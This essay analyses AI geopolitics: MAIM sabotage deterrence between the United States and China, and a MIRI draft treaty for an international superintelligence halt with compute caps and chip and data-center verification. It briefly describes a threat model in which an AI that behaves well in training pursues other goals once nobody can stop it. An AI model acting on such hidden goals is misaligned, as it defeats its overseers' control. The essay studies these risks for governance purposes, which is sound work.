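Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a rival's progress in AI is hard to detect. Foreign governments can count chips, measure electricity use and photograph data centers, but these observations are a poor guide to progress that comes from better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less computing power than its American rivals, surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

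A state might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack a harmless project, or it might miss a new technique and do nothing while China gains a decisive advantage. False alarms are a serious problem if real bids for dominance are rare. If one large project in 20 were such a bid, and an intelligence service correctly identified 90% of the bids and 90% of the harmless projects, only about a third of its alarms would be real. Waiting for better evidence would be dangerous if a breakthrough could come suddenly. Arnold fears that each side would then want to strike first because it expects the other to do the same.

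Spying can make matters worse, because an agent who can tell how close a lab is to superintelligence can probably also steal its research. The target then can't know whether a rival is checking on it or trying to overtake it. The United States and China also differ in how much they can see of each other's work. American labs have weak security, which helps Chinese spies. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, though they publish many of their models.

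Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden jumps raise the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are right that racing is dangerous too, but MAIM requires better intelligence than a race does, because a state that is merely racing doesn't have to decide which foreign data center to attack. Their better argument is that MAIM would encourage states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need to see a violation before it could credibly threaten sabotage, but would need that threat to obtain the inspections that reveal violations. Spies can already provide some information, so the problem isn't fully circular, but MAIM would be least reliable in its early years.

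METR found much of the evidence at Anthropic ambiguous, even with the company's cooperation. A foreign intelligence service would probably notice a huge project, but it would have much more trouble telling whether the project was three months or three years from a decisive advantage.

### Whether the lead is decisive and the target vulnerable

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either the United States or China will get far enough ahead to justify an attack. They cite the small American lead, the risk of theft, and the possibility that China could protect its nuclear forces. The political scientist James Fearon also argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to neutralize a nuclear arsenal (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

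Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could magnify the lead. This is a fair reply to an argument from today's small lead, but such a recursion would be harder to detect in time. For MAIM to be useful, the recursion has to be fast enough to give the leader a decisive advantage and slow enough for rivals to notice and respond. Delaney thinks that a recursion lasting months to years would probably meet both conditions. If it takes days, sabotage would come too late, and if it takes a decade, rivals could catch up with little need for sabotage.

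A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts the theft of a model as a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between states. Theft would narrow the gap, and with less risk of war than a missile strike. But if nobody can reliably control the stolen model, two states would then have a dangerous model instead of one.

The critics also doubt that sabotage would be reliable, because a state could rebuild its data centers, spread training across many sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, that lab security is weak, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting against all of this would take a lot of time and money. This is one of their strongest replies for the near future.

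MAIM becomes weaker over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that sabotaging data centers doesn't stop algorithms and chips from improving, so a state may eventually be able to go beyond the current frontier without a large data center. AI may also become good enough at fixing software flaws to protect its own developers from cyberattacks. If cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect MAIM to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this, and want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can replace it with an arrangement they can verify.

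### The risk of war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that a state could attack too early on the basis of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defense for aggression, since a state that seeks total dominance is the one upsetting the balance. That may be a good moral argument, but a government that believes it is building superintelligence for peaceful purposes will probably still see an attack on its data centers as an attack on the country.

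Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of threat as evidence that vague redlines can deter. But a threat that deters China from attacking the power grid may also deter it from attacking a data center. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, which Wildeford and Delaney describe as a risky alternative to accepting MAIM.

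The risk of war may also make the threat work. Suppose that an attempt at sabotage has a 50% chance of success and a 5% chance of starting a war in which each side would lose 1,000. The risk of war lowers the expected value of racing from +12.5 to −37.5, so the racer should hold back. The threat is also credible, because the other state would expect to lose 145 by doing nothing and 122.5 by attacking. A 5% chance of war is enough to deter this racer even if the sabotage never works.

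Abecassis warns that MAIM could drift from denying a rival its project to punishing that rival more broadly. Strategists generally consider punishment less stable than denial. The example also assumes that both sides know the odds. If the racer believes the chance of war is 1%, it will carry on, and the other state will attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that states would have a motive for sabotage even if nobody had thought of MAIM, and that agreeing on an escalation ladder in advance is safer than improvising in a crisis. This is probably right if states would attack anyway, but otherwise a doctrine that makes sabotage more acceptable could cause a war.

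### Whether leaders believe in it

Deterrence also depends on what leaders think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that "key stakeholders have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work." A government won't hold back unless it expects sabotage, and its rivals won't threaten sabotage unless they see its project as dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks. That is a good reason to think states will have the means for sabotage, but political leaders decide whether to use them, and they may not be persuaded until very late.

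Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These estimates are one analyst's judgments, but they show how quickly the odds fall when a strategy needs several things to go right. One reason to doubt that deterrence will work is that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

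Neither the United States nor China appears to have adopted MAIM as policy, though both talk about AI in ways that make parts of it more plausible. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to the belief that would lead a rival to consider sabotage. But he says it as a reason to stay ahead, and shows no sign of expecting China to attack American projects. *We’re all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, though this warning falls far short of announcing a redline.

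Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States more resilient, so that it can deter conflict without disrupting its own technological progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience, along with mutual restraint and reassurance, in place of threats of preventive war. Resilience reduces the damage a rival's AI could do, and therefore the pressure to attack early. It would help little against a rival that had gained a decisive advantage, or against an AI that nobody could control.

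Some of MAIM's critics would keep the threat of force but use it to enforce a halt. MIRI recalls that its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would agree to halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

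## An international halt and how it could be verified

### Why a halt would have to be global

Yudkowsky's call to destroy rogue data centers comes from his belief that nobody can win the race. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will cause human extinction. Developers set an AI's goals only indirectly, by adjusting up to trillions of numbers until it behaves as they want, and they can't read its goals off those numbers. A system that behaves well in training may pursue other goals once nobody can stop it. If so, whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else, however large their lead.

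In the two-state game, this amounts to setting *p* close to 100%. If one state races while the other holds back, both lose 1,000. A government that accepted the argument would gain almost nothing by stopping unless it also stopped everyone else.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted an agreement for an international halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

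They think a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, and say many experts put the risk at around that level. But at that level of risk, a state in the two-state game should hold back only if it is fairly sure that its rival will too. A halt therefore depends more on verification if the danger is 10% than if it is 50%.

### What the MIRI draft would require

Proposals to cap computing power go back several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft is far more detailed.

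The United States and China would lead the agreement and form an Executive Council, which other powerful states could later join. The Council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the agreement day to day. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow, because members could keep using AI chips under supervision and outsiders could face sanctions.

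The main limits are on computing power, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations chips perform, and measures the computing power of groups of chips relative to Nvidia's H100.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
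| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training above 10²² FLOP but below those limits | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

The last rule would affect few individuals, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but the first would affect AI companies immediately. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

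The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, help developers spread training across hidden sites, or improve AI chips. Work on specialized systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top AI companies together employ only about 5,000 researchers.

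If a country suspected a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval requires consensus, which is a serious weakness because the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired the provision, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, both countries would also run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns, which partly compensates for this weakness.

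Enforcement would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Even after leaving, it would face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

The agreement has no end date and might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. They would also want broad agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

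Other proposals differ in when the restrictions would start and end. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty to stop training the most powerful general systems now, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. *A Narrow Path*, published by the nonprofit ControlAI in 2024, proposes a 20-year ban on superintelligence, with earlier prohibitions on dangerous steps such as building AI systems that improve other AI systems. States would use the time to build stable international institutions and develop a science of intelligence that could make later development safe. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes capping the computing power used to train and run AI, at levels well above MIRI's. He sets no date for lifting the cap, and wants companies to build controllable tools in the meantime.

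### MIRI's comparison of four futures

Barnett and Scher (2025), members of the same MIRI team, had already compared a halt with its alternatives in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They rate four scenarios by how likely each is to lead to catastrophe.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
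| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A US national project could keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it risks the attack, loss of control and abuse of power that Katzke and Futerman describe. Under light-touch regulation, companies race each other, and powerful models leak or become freely available. Barnett and Scher doubt this can last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes militarily important. Threats of sabotage would slow development, but they would have the same problems as MAIM, escalation and poor visibility.

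A halt rates well partly because the ratings are for a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but this doesn't raise any of the halt's risk ratings. A halt that collapsed after five years might leave several states with secret projects and less trust than before. The low rating for loss of control is therefore a reason to want a successful halt, but it is little help in estimating how likely one is.

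For now, they ask only that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments would not have to decide now whether to use it, so someone who thinks a halt would be premature could still support building it.

### Verification step by step

Inspectors would start by counting chips. New chips are easier to count because a few companies control the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data center. Older chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, which also has its own growing chip industry.

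The next task is to find the data centers. An H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. Small sites are much easier to hide but take longer to train a model, as these estimates from the draft show.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit | Target date for registering it | How easy it is to find |
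|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably within reach of intelligence agencies |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips might escape detection and could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two weeks. But that limit is cautious. The same cluster would need more than three years for a training run 100 times as large, which would give spies and informants much longer to find it.

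Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must check what the chips are doing. The chips in a data center exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so inspectors could connect them with slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. They could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.

For now, reliable checks would need inspectors on site. Chips that could securely report their own use would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think a version that could resist tampering by a capable state would take another two to five years to develop. Fitting it to existing chips might take one or two years more. Under the draft, a facility would be switched off until inspectors can verify it.

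To find secret sites, governments would look for unexplained power use, follow smuggling networks and interview technicians. Inspectors might visit aluminum smelters to check that nobody had turned them into data centers. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, since a large secret project would need many people to keep quiet. A few researchers looking for a better algorithm on ordinary computers would be much harder to catch, and no existing method can reliably detect them.

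Counting new chips and finding large data centers look feasible today. Checking how chips are used is feasible if states accept foreign inspectors, but doing it remotely still needs research. Detecting small secret projects remains an unsolved problem.

### How better algorithms erode the limit

The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued during a halt, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP after five years would be as capable as one trained with about 240 times as much at the start. Inspectors would also have to look for smaller clusters each year. To give the same protection, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years, and after three years a single H100 would exceed it.

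Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. Such advances are their main reason for restricting research, which they acknowledge is normally a bad idea. The rest of the agreement therefore depends on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part to verify.

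The events of 2026 have made verification harder. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem capable enough to contribute much to AI research just by being run. METR's finding that AI probably explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that this is no longer true. Verifying a halt agreed today would require checking that companies weren't using existing models to look for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues accept that this would require more invasive monitoring, and say it might become impossible if capabilities advance much further.

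### Objections and replies

Many people expect states to cheat, but according to the draft, large projects are hard to hide, and a government has little reason to cheat if it believes superintelligence would kill its own citizens too. This is convincing for a government that holds that belief, but one that puts the risk at 2% would still be tempted to cheat, and might openly leave the agreement. Because the draft lets states keep their chips, that government could then restart quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories could delay it by a decade or more, but would sacrifice the benefits of current AI. Scher and colleagues also mention a compromise in which the United States and China would each have a kill switch for the other's data centers.

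The lost benefits could be large even if current models stay in use, since better general-purpose AI might speed up medicine and science. Scher and colleagues accept this loss. Specialized AI could provide some of the same benefits, and the technical body could approve larger training runs for uses such as medicine. Whether the rest is worth giving up depends mostly on how likely catastrophe is. Delaying cures by 20 years is reasonable if it avoids a 10% chance of extinction, but it would be a terrible choice if there were no real danger.

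A halt would also give its enforcers a lot of power. Two governments would control the Council, supervise most of the world's AI chips and keep files on researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is far more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Yet Barnett and Scher give a halt the same medium rating for lock-in as light-touch regulation, the current approach. Their ratings support the claim that a halt is less dangerous in this respect than a national project, but not that it is less dangerous than the current approach.

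Amodei argues that authoritarian states would not comply. The draft is designed for countries that distrust each other, and would place American inspectors in Chinese data centers and Chinese inspectors in American ones. This is a good reply for large data centers but a weaker one for secret research, because detecting such research depends on informants, who would take a much greater risk in China than in the United States.

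Enforcement would also rest on threats much like MAIM's. Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", and their list of responses resembles MAIM's escalation ladder. A treaty would improve on MAIM by setting clear limits in advance, providing inspections and requiring an attacker to explain its aims. Members would also promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. That promise might work when a coalition confronts a small state. If the violator were China or the United States, it would probably mean little, and an attack would carry the same risk of nuclear war as under MAIM.

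### What governments have done

The United States and China agreed during Trump's visit to China in May to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they had held the first round by late September. At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi formally established the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

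The White House's name for this, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) just uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes notes in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the governments haven't said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

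Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The dispute over chips remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

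A dialogue and an alert channel resemble the early stages of Scher and colleagues' plan, which begins with joint declarations and communication channels and limits training only later. They are not a halt, because they don't limit any training run or require either government to declare its chips or admit inspectors.

Xi sounded more open to cooperation in Shenzhen than Trump did. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it. This is some evidence that China is not the only obstacle to an agreement. But China gives up little by calling for coordination, and the country that is behind has more to gain from slowing the leader.

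Chinese officials and commentators are also suspicious of American motives. Beijing dismissed Amodei's slowdown plan as a Cold War script. Before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the United States wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments matched their policies to their stated aims.

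Gilad Abiri suggests in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Shared release rules would be easier to negotiate than a halt, but they wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally.

In autumn 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. That December, US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building new AI data centers. This could slow American companies, but without an international agreement it would not slow Chinese ones.

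Polling suggests that many Americans sympathize. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre leads, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favored fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe, so support for a permanent ban is lower.
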